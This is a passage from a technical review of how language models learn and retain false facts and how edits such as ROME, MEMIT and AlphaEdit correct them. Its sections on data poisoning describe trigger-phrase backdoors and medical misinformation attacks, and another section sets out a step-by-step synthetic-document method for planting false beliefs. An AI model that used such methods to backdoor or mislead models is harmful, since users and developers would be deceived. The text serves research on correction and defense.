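| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that suppressing these neurons improves performance across fields. Compared with the unchanged model, however, only titles and authors improved by more than a point, while years and venues got worse. The results look better against the random control because switching off random neurons lowered accuracy in every field. That comparison gave a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual 0.05 limit. The researchers left out venue as a tie, and with only four fields, the test could not have reached 0.05 however large the effect.

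The gains are also small for the sample size. Each condition had about 100 references, so the improvement in authors amounts to roughly six more correct author lists, which could easily be chance. Another result from the same experiment suggests how noisy the measurements are. Multiplying the DOI neurons by four should have increased errors, and it did for DOIs, but it also raised author accuracy to 23.7%, the same accuracy that suppressing the author neurons produced.

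Amplification had much larger effects, lowering accuracy in all five targeted fields. But the researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, and a disturbance that strong might do damage wherever it occurs. Amplifying the title neurons reduced author accuracy to zero and DOI accuracy to 2.4%, which looks more like general disruption than a specific mechanism for inventing titles.

The experiment is a reasonable first test of whether particular neurons contribute to citation errors, but it doesn't yet offer a dependable way to reduce them. Suppressing neurons also adds no information to the model, so it can help only if the weights already hold the right name and something else prevents the model from producing it. It can't recover correct author names for an article that doesn't exist.

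## Training experiments: how false facts are learned and how firmly they are held

To find out how a model learns a claim, researchers write a statement that was not in the model's training data, then test the model before and after training on it. These experiments concern learned falsehoods, but they are also relevant to correction, because a developer who wants to remove a false claim through training has to replace one learned answer with another.

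### Repetition and spacing

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and added them to the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 training steps apart. Others appeared ten times in different wording, or only once. The researchers tracked the log probability the model gave to key phrases about each subject.

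Every exposure raised the log probability at once, and it then sank as the model trained on other text. A model therefore learns a fact when the gains accumulate faster than they fade. To measure the fading, Chang and colleagues calculated the share R of the total gain that was left t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = (ℓ_t − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the log probability of the phrase. R fell in nearly a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of t:

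R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a × log(t₂/t₁)

The model thus lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. The constant a measures the speed of forgetting. Midway through pretraining, it was 0.25 for exact phrases after identical repeats and 0.21 after paraphrases. Identical repeats produced larger gains at first, but those gains faded faster, so both kinds of repetition ended up at a similar level. The advantage of paraphrases was less consistent late in pretraining.

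If too much other text separates exposures to a fact, the model loses the gain from each one before the next and never learns the fact, however long it trains. Chang and colleagues call the longest workable interval the learnability threshold. Such a threshold would help explain why models recall rarely cited papers poorly. It would also make a myth repeated on thousands of web pages much easier to learn than an invented reference in a few dozen papers. However, the researchers always repeated passages 100 steps apart and extrapolated the threshold from the forgetting curves, so it remains a hypothesis.

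*FOREVER* (2026) did vary the intervals, in a setting where developers replay old training material so that a model retains it. With the same amount of replay, intervals that grew over time worked better than equal or shrinking ones. *When to Review* (2026) adapts a flashcard algorithm for the same purpose, scheduling each text according to how well the model still predicts it. A developer who trains a model on corrections could choose such a schedule, although falsehoods on the web don't follow one.

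### How few documents are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and wrote normally otherwise. With 100, the attack failed. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

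*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) simulated an attack that used false claims instead of a trigger. It replaced a small part of The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, with medical misinformation. According to a summary by NYU Langone, a medical center in New York, corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm. For the 13-billion-weight models that Souly and colleagues trained, 0.001% would be 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as the 250 poisoned documents contained. As a defense, the medical study proposes checking a model's output against a database of known medical relationships, which does not change the weights.

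Neither study shows how many documents it takes to teach a model one particular falsehood. The medical result concerns the overall risk of harmful answers. In the trigger-phrase study, no clean text showed the model what should normally follow the phrase, whereas a myth about the brain competes with pages that correct it. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examines this competition by training models further on controlled mixtures of established facts and their false counterparts, and using probes to look for the point at which a model's internal representation shifts from the true version to the false one.

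### Whether later training washes a falsehood out

Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued its pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger gradually became less effective, at a rate that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned documents. They had only three such runs and drew no general rule from them.

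In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to a fact when a model later learns others. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on twenty invented facts in sequence. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. In some runs, they taught each fact by repeating one statement in two formats. In others, they used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact.

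After the twentieth fact, the models trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen correctly, and those trained on varied examples answered 46%. In a further experiment, the researchers taught one fact and then ten more, varying the method separately for each stage. The method used for the later facts made nearly all the difference:

| How the first fact was taught | Correct answers about it after ten facts taught by repetition | Correct answers about it after ten facts taught by varied examples |
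|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Repetition changed the weights more, which may account for part of the damage to earlier facts.

A model that no longer answers with a fact may still hold traces of it. In 54 cases from the repeated-statement runs, the model failed every question about an earlier fact, and most of its wrong answers gave the newest fact. Yet the statement of the earlier fact kept a median of 69% of its original gain in log probability. Later training had apparently changed the model's answers without undoing what it had learned. O'Neill and colleagues caution that they measured the probability of only one sentence per fact and did not show that anyone could recover the forgotten answers.

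### Synthetic document finetuning

Synthetic document finetuning trains a finished model on many generated documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, an open chat model. One of the claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. The procedure has five steps:

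1. Researchers write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then thinks of specific documents of each type and writes them.
3. A language model criticizes and revises the drafts. The most useful revisions make the documents state the claim more directly and agree better with the description.
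4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated answers.
5. They train the chat model to predict all of this text, as in pretraining, except that it does not have to predict the tag.

For each claim, Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, which cost about $80 to generate. The procedure does not require the claim to be false, so a developer could use it to teach a correction by describing the real world in the first step.

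Models typically learned the planted claims from between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, many more than the 250 used in the poisoning experiments, probably because most of the claims contradicted what the models had already learned. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents also worked. Variety in the documents mattered more for using a claim indirectly than for answering direct questions about it. A model trained on paraphrases of one description could repeat the claim, but models trained on many kinds of document were better at reasoning from it.

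It made little difference whether the documents cited prestigious institutions, fictional ones or none at all. When every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, only the most implausible claims took hold less firmly, even though the models could recognize the warning if asked about it. The only approach that failed for every kind of claim was training on chats with an instruction to pretend that the false information was true.

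### Twenty-four false facts and three tests

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in four classes of plausibility:

| Class | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
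| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge that contradicts it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

They compared synthetic documents with prompting and localized editing. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive instructions for each fact and kept the most effective one. For localized editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights to link a subject to a new answer. They asked how deeply a model believed each claim, meaning how far it treated the claim like something it had learned in ordinary training. They divided depth of belief into generality, robustness and internal representation.

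Generality means that the model uses the claim even when the prompt doesn't mention it. For the cake claim, the researchers asked for code to run a smart oven, safety advice for a commercial bakery kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their operating temperature. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well, though less so for egregious falsehoods in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Success was least informative for claims about events after the training data ends, because the unmodified model already found many of them plausible.

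To test robustness, the researchers told the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a text that contained the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, unless the claim was egregious. For instance, the model that learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

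Longer reasoning did little to make the model reject the planted claims. Slocum and colleagues planted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B and had it write up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning before answering. In one answer it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes and still settled on 450°F. Models rarely switched between the false claim and the true one partway through their reasoning, possibly because nobody had trained them to question what they have learned.

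The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit. Each of its edits links one subject to one object, so the researchers had to break each multi-paragraph description into single-sentence facts, and making more edits per fact did not reliably help. The results show that AlphaEdit is poorly suited to planting a whole story, but they are weaker evidence about short corrections, such as replacing one paper's author.

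Stating a false fact in the prompt can come closer to the effect of training on synthetic documents if the model has first been trained with such prompts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a prompt that stated the fact. They then gave it new false facts in the same format. On simple questions, the share of answers that treated the new fact as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% to 86%. But when a user challenged the answer, the model still abandoned the fact more often than models trained on synthetic documents about it.

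### Why adversarial probes caught most planted facts

For the third test, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe on the edited model's internal activity while it processed ordinary true and false statements, then applied the probe to the planted claims. With both prompting and synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for egregious claims. Prompted models often abandoned the same claims under pressure, so passing this test doesn't show that a model holds a claim firmly.

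An adversarial probe is a stricter test because its training examples include planted facts. An ordinary probe learns whatever separates familiar truths from familiar falsehoods, while an adversarial one can use any difference that also separates planted falsehoods from truths, even one unrelated to whether the model accepts the claim. The researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of these 60 facts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each fact.

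This probe identified most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all the claims about events after the training data ends and three of the five about earlier events. Without the planted true facts, a probe could succeed just by recognizing which facts came from synthetic documents.

The researchers broke the probe down into recognizable concepts to see what it relied on. Besides truth and falsehood, they found concepts related to hypothetical situations and to how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages did, so the probe may have detected the documents' unusual style. That would explain how a model could represent a planted claim differently from a true one and still rely on it. It is hard to tell whether the probe detected style or falsehood in egregious claims, which also did badly in the robustness tests.

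*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* raises the broader objection that current measures cannot distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that plays the role of believing it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also notes that planted beliefs may depend on context. Slocum and colleagues partly answer the role-playing objection. When they told an unmodified model to pretend that a claim was true, it kept up the pretense well on direct questions but poorly when asked to examine its own reasoning. A model that kept up the role under every test would still appear to believe the claim. For correction, it matters most whether the false answer comes back, and the robustness tests address that more directly.

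### Related beliefs and downstream behavior

*What happens when you train models on false facts* asks whether a planted claim changes a model's view of related statements. It trained two small Llama models on synthetic documents for three claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, a newly discovered dwarf planet, and mathematics whose results depend on location. A probe then estimated how true each model considered the claim itself, statements that the claim would make more likely, and the negations of those statements. The table shows how the estimates changed on a scale from 0 to 1:

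| Planted claim | Model size (weights) | The claim itself | Related statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cake baking | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3 billion | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8 billion | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

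The model's probability estimate for the planted claim always rose. Estimates for related statements also rose in the smaller model, but in the larger one they clearly rose only for mathematics. For the other two claims, the larger model's estimates fell slightly for both the related statements and their negations. A statement and its negation can't both become less likely, so changes of that size are probably noise. With only 20 statements in each group, the experiment suggests that planting a claim can change a model's estimates for related statements, but not reliably.

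In 2026, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The sentiment of their answers changed on direct questions about these subjects, but not on loosely related questions or in practical tasks. By contrast, training on politically slanted conversations did affect a later task that measured gender bias.

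The tasks were different, which may explain why this seems to contradict the smart-oven result. Code for an oven needs a temperature, so a model that has learned the wrong one will probably use it. Facts about factory farming don't determine in the same way how a model should carry out a task. A claim's effect on a task may depend on whether the task needs it. A developer who checks a correction only with direct questions could therefore miss tasks where the model still acts on the old claim.

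Planting claims can also have side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on synthetic documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell whether things were real or fictional. The models' scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so those tests would not have revealed the damage. In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, true and false statements also became harder to separate inside the model, but training on mathematics problems had a similar effect, so falsehood may not be the only cause. Nobody appears to have checked whether documents that teach a true correction do the same damage. Such damage would matter for citations, because the model needs to recognize when a work does not exist.

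### Correcting a falsehood by training on the truth

A planted claim lasts longer if the model found it plausible to begin with. Slocum and colleagues measured plausibility by the probability that the model, before training, gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This measure predicted success well on most of their tests, accounting for about 60% of the variation between facts (r² near 0.6). An egregious falsehood, unlike a plausible one, conflicts with the model's other knowledge, and asking the model to think critically can be enough to expose it.

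Invented references are nearly always plausible in this sense. They consist of text to which a language model gave a high probability, and an article by real marketing researchers in a real journal contradicts nothing in basic science or history. A later model that learned such a reference from published papers would probably hold it about as firmly as the false claims about recent events, so asking the model to reconsider would do little good. However, most invented references appear in far fewer than the 2,000 or more documents that planting a false fact usually took.

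Training documents that quote an invented reference and label it as fabricated might make a model more likely to treat it as real, because similar labels in the experiments with warnings did not stop models from accepting plausible claims. Documents that state only the truth, such as what the supposed authors really published, seem safer. Training on real papers could also give a model more genuine references to recall, though it could still invent false ones.

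Few experiments have trained a model on the truth after it learned a falsehood. *Targeted Insertion, Untargeted Reversal*, a student project by Le-Cascarino, planted false beliefs with synthetic documents and then tried to reverse them, but it tracked both stages with 34 questions, too few to settle how well such corrections work. The larger studies did not test this kind of correction. O'Neill and colleagues taught further facts that did not contradict the earlier ones, and Slocum and colleagues mostly replaced true knowledge with false. Replacing false knowledge with true could be easier, since a true answer fits better with the rest of what the model has learned. Researchers could test this by planting a plausible falsehood, training the model on the truth, and checking which answer it gives under the pressure that Slocum and colleagues applied.

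## Factual editing: the methods and their own test results

Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of generated documents to change one belief. Factual editing methods usually start from a single statement, such as "The Space Needle is in Paris", and many calculate the new weights directly. Most of the well-known methods are locate-then-edit methods, which find the layers that matter for recalling a fact and then change only the weights there. The simplest is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues based on their causal tracing results and which later methods extend.

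### How ROME rewrites one fact

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first produces a list of activations, one for each neuron, and the second, W, turns that list into the layer's output. ROME changes only W. In ROME, a key k is the whole list of activations at the last token of the subject's name, whereas in the account by Geva and colleagues a key is one neuron's pattern. The value v = Wk is the layer's output for that subject and can encode many of the subject's properties at once.

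To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes three steps:

1. It finds the subject's key, k*. The model reads "The Space Needle" after 50 short random passages, and ROME averages the neuron activities at the last token of the name. Averaging makes the key depend less on the preceding words.
2. It finds a new value, v*. Starting from the layer's normal output, ROME searches for a replacement that makes the model predict "Paris" when asked for the city. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the subject remains a tower. The weights don't change during this search.
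3. It changes W so that k* produces v*.

Many different changes to W would satisfy the third step. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys, k₁ to kₙ, which it samples from Wikipedia text. If Δ is the change to W, ROME minimizes

‖Δk₁‖² + … + ‖Δkₙ‖², subject to Δk* = v* − Wk*

The sampled keys enter the solution only through the matrix C = k₁k₁ᵀ + … + kₙkₙᵀ, where ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C records which directions the keys from ordinary text tend to point in. Setting the derivative to zero, with a column of multipliers Λ for the constraint, gives ΔC = Λk*ᵀ and therefore Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. The constraint then determines Λ, and the edited matrix is

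W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The added part is a column multiplied by a row, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix. For any other key k, the output changes by

(v* − Wk*) × ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The first factor is the full change made to the edited subject, and the second is the share of that change applied to k. This share is 1 for k* and ideally close to 0 for any other k.

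### A worked example

Suppose each key and value has two numbers, and W and C are both the identity matrix, so every key originally produces itself. The edited subject's key is k* = (1, 0), and the desired value is v* = (0, 2). The full change is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). Since C⁻¹k* is (1, 0) and the denominator is 1, ROME adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0). The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

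The key (0, 1) does not overlap with k* and keeps its value. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k* and receives 0.6 of the full change, which moves its value from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 2), the value meant for the edited subject. If this key belonged to another Seattle landmark, the layer would now produce the same output for that landmark and the Space Needle, and the model might put both in Paris.

C can reduce such spillover. It is the identity matrix if the sample contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. Suppose that the sample also contains (0.6, 0.8) nine times. Changing that key's output now costs much more in the total that ROME minimizes, so the solution avoids it:

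| Key | Original value | After the edit, C the identity | After the edit, (0.6, 0.8) common in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 2) | (0.51, 0.98) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, −0.28) |

The common key now receives only about 9% of the change, but the rare key (0, 1) is no longer protected from it. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so such conflicts are much easier to avoid. But C protects subjects in proportion to how much their keys resemble those in the sample, so an obscure paper whose key is unlike any in the Wikipedia sample may get less protection than a famous landmark.

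### Scores and datasets

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) set out three requirements that most later tests have kept under varying names. After an edit, the model should give the new answer to the original prompt (success), give it when the prompt is reworded (paraphrase), and keep its answers to unrelated prompts unchanged (locality).

Two datasets dominate the testing of factual edits. The older one, zsRE (short for zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions and answers. An edit succeeds only if the new answer becomes the model's top prediction. To test locality, evaluators ask the model about a randomly chosen unrelated fact. Meng and colleagues consider this a weak check because damage is most likely to affect closely related subjects.

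CounterFact is a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records has a false statement to insert, such as a wrong city for a landmark. The false answer starts out less probable than the true one, so the edit has to override an association the model has already learned. Each record also has two paraphrases and, on average, about four to ten prompts about neighboring subjects for which the original answer is correct.

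On CounterFact, an edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, even if neither is the top prediction. The locality score is the share of neighboring prompts for which the original answer is still more probable than the new one. A model with meaningless probabilities would therefore score about 50% on all three measures, but near zero on zsRE. Locality is below 100% even before editing, because the unedited model gets some of the neighbors wrong, so it is more useful to compare the locality score with its value before editing.

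None of the tests behind these scores includes a negated question. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this omission hides shallow edits.

### ROME's results on single edits

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 CounterFact records, making one edit at a time. The table gives percentages:

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
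| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND, a learned editor | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Every editing method scores very well on success alone. Ordinary fine-tuning also produced the new answer for many neighboring subjects. Limiting the weight changes protected those subjects, but the edit then carried over poorly to reworded prompts. ROME did well on all three scores. On GPT-J, with 2,000 records, it reached 99.9% for success, 99.1% for reworded prompts and 78.9% for neighboring subjects.

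The researchers also had 15 volunteers compare text from models edited with ROME and with limited fine-tuning. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the inserted fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, which the automatic scores had not shown.

After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister, and was known for inventing the first vaccine. The edit had generalized, since the model used the new field in sentences about Curie's collaborators and achievements. But the model also made up the vaccine detail, which fit the new field but wasn't part of the edit. Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model will still generate plausible claims without evidence. A correct edit could have the same side effect. If a developer corrected a researcher's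 field, the model might invent papers in that field.

ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing the answer to "Who wrote this paper?" doesn't change the answer to "What did this person write?", which needs a second edit.

### MEMIT: thousands of edits at once

ROME was a research tool for editing single facts, and repeated use damages the model. On GPT-J, ROME worked well for up to 10 successive edits but was getting worse by 32. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT to edit thousands of facts. MEMIT calculates all the edits together and divides them among several layers.

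For each layer, MEMIT collects the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the gaps between desired and current values in a matrix R. It then makes the change

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over sampled keys, multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect existing facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT have the same goal: preserving old associations while adding new ones. ROME requires the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT allows some error in the new facts to reduce error in the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity matrix, MEMIT would move the edited subject's value from (1, 0) to (0.5, 1), only halfway to the target of (0, 2). A smaller C₀ would bring it closer to the target but change the values for other keys more.

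In GPT-J, MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8. It first finds an internal state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer, then works upward from layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change. MEMIT then reruns the model to measure the remaining change, and layer 4 supplies a fifth of that, layer 5 a quarter, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each layer contributes about equally. Meng and colleagues spread the change across layers because earlier work had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust.

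They then inserted 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J:

| Method | Success | Paraphrase | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

ROME's scores were no better than chance. MEND kept its high locality by changing almost nothing. The fine-tuned model could no longer write coherent text. MEMIT clearly did best, although locality fell by about ten points. MEMIT scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8% on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights.

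The zsRE results are more relevant to correction because the researchers inserted 10,000 true facts in that test. Editing raised the share of correct top predictions from 26.4% to 96.7% on the original questions and from 25.8% to 89.7% on paraphrases, while accuracy on unrelated facts barely changed. Some kinds of fact were harder to edit than others. For example, all the methods had trouble changing which sport an athlete plays.

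### AlphaEdit: keeping edits away from preserved keys

MEMIT makes changes to preserved keys costly but still allows them, and the damage can build up when edits arrive in successive batches. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule such changes out. They collect the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and look for directions that these keys don't use. Together, those directions form the null space. A projection matrix P discards every part of an edit that lies outside the null space, so that

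(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer then gives the same output as before for every preserved key, however large the edit. AlphaEdit also penalizes changes to the keys of earlier edits, so that a new batch doesn't undo them.

The two-dimensional example also shows the limit of this approach. To preserve (0.6, 0.8) exactly, an edit can use only the direction at right angles to it, (0.8, −0.6). This still gives the edited subject its new value, but (0, 1) moves to (0.75, −0.5). If both keys had to stay fixed, no direction would be left for the edit. A real layer has many more directions, but still a finite number.

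In practice, few directions are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as free if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the preserved keys use it, is at most 0.01. The protection is therefore approximate even for the sampled keys, and it doesn't extend to keys outside the sample.

They tested 2,000 CounterFact edits in 20 successive batches of 100. Each cell in the two middle columns gives success, paraphrase and locality:

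| Model | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | Locality before editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 89.5 |
| GPT-J | 98.6 / 95.5 / 63.6 | 99.8 / 96.4 / 75.5 | 83.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 94.7 / 85.8 / 60.5 | 99.5 / 94.0 / 66.4 | 78.5 |

AlphaEdit scored better in every comparison, and by a wide margin on Llama 3, but locality on Llama 3 still fell by almost 22 points. The guarantee for sampled keys evidently doesn't protect all the neighboring subjects in CounterFact, whose keys are the most likely to overlap with the edited subject's.

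Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit*", obtained nearly the same success, paraphrase and locality scores on these three models. The method also worked well on Qwen2.5-3B, with 99.8% success and 80.0% locality, but not on Gemma 2 2B, where success was only 45.3%. They suspect that Gemma's additional normalization step, which rescales the MLP's output, distorts the edit. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but even the unedited Phi-3 scored close to chance, so that test is weak evidence about the method.

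The researchers then continued to 10,000 edits on four models. After 5,000 edits, success had dropped to between 48% and 49% on all four, again no better than chance. The edits may have used up the free directions, but that would not explain why GPT-J was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits, and the researchers could not rule out a fault in the evaluation. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the three main scores were high, and could not tell whether the edits or the published code caused it.

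### Learned editors

MEND, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains a second, smaller network to make the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning on one corrected answer tends to overfit, so the model learns that example but mishandles paraphrases and changes unrelated answers. MEND's second network takes the gradient fine-tuning would use and transforms it into a better weight change.

The gradient for a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns contains 100 million numbers, too many for a small network to process. For a single token, however, this gradient is always a column multiplied by a row. MEND's editor therefore takes only that column and row as input, 20,000 numbers in all, and outputs a new column and row whose product is the edit.

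To train the editor, the researchers give it many practice edits, each with a reworded question and an unrelated one. After each edit, they measure how badly the edited model answers the reworded question and how much its answer to the unrelated question has changed. They then adjust the editor, but not the original model, to reduce both. Training takes less than a day on one GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion weights, and each edit afterwards is fast. In the MEMIT comparison, MEND processed 10,000 edits in 98 seconds, while MEMIT took more than seven hours.

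However, the editor is trained for one particular set of weights. According to *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks* (2023), it gradually stops working as edits move the model away from those weights. A successor, MALMEN, can edit thousands of facts at once. *PropMEND* (2025) changes how the editor is trained, aiming to make a new fact carry over to related questions.

### Memories and prompts

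Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the corrections separately. In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) propose SERAC, which stores edits in a memory as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". When a question arrives, a classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to it. If the highest probability is at least 50%, a small second model answers the question using that edit. Otherwise the original model answers.

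SERAC separates deciding when an answer should change from deciding what it should become, while ROME has to handle both with one matrix. The classifier can learn that an edit about the prime minister also affects "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", even though the wording and the answer differ. SERAC can also work with a model whose weights are inaccessible. But it corrects an answer only if the classifier recognizes that the question is related to an edit, and the original model still contains the old answer.

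GRACE, described in *Aging with GRACE* (2022), makes a similar decision inside the model, using a codebook added to one layer. Each entry has a key, a replacement value and a radius. If the model's internal state falls within the radius of a key, GRACE substitutes the stored value. For each new correction, GRACE adds an entry if no existing key is nearby. If a nearby key has the same answer, GRACE widens that key's radius, and if the answers differ, it splits the region between the two answers. The radius controls the same tradeoff as in ROME's spillover example, because widening it catches more paraphrases but also other subjects.

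WISE stores new knowledge in a second memory beside the model's original one and splits the edits into separate parts to reduce conflicts. Liu and colleagues object that such methods add knowledge without discarding outdated facts, so the system has to keep growing.

The simplest option, used by IKE, is to put the correction in the prompt, which requires no change to the weights. But someone has to supply the right correction with every relevant question, and models don't always follow it. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models also abandoned prompted claims under pressure more often than claims they had been trained on.

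### Recent methods and facts that depend on an edit

The standard scores mostly test whether a model can repeat a new fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training models to use it. For the new fact that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's, the method generates a short story explaining his appointment. The model then writes questions that combine the new fact with something it already knows, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt, and the edited model learns to give the same answers, mostly without seeing the story.

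The researchers compared this with older methods on Qwen3-32B, using realistic updates about officials, chief executives and headquarters. The last two columns cover questions that require reasoning from the new facts:

| Method | Paraphrase | Locality | Reasoning from an edit | Reasoning from two or three edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.7 | 76.3 | 3.0 | 13.5 |
| MEMIT | 61.7 | 80.7 | 3.6 | 15.6 |
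| AlphaEdit | 63.2 | 85.9 | 4.3 | 15.6 |
| Same training, direct questions only | 98.2 | 91.7 | 88.7 | 62.5 |
| Training on multi-step questions | 99.4 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 71.9 |

The locate-then-edit methods rarely gave the model a fact it could reason with. Training on direct and multi-step questions worked better, but most of the improvement came from the training procedure itself, since training on direct questions alone achieved 88.7%. The multi-step questions helped most when an answer depended on several edits. This approach is closer to synthetic document finetuning than to ROME, and it lacks the convenience of calculating an edit from one sentence.

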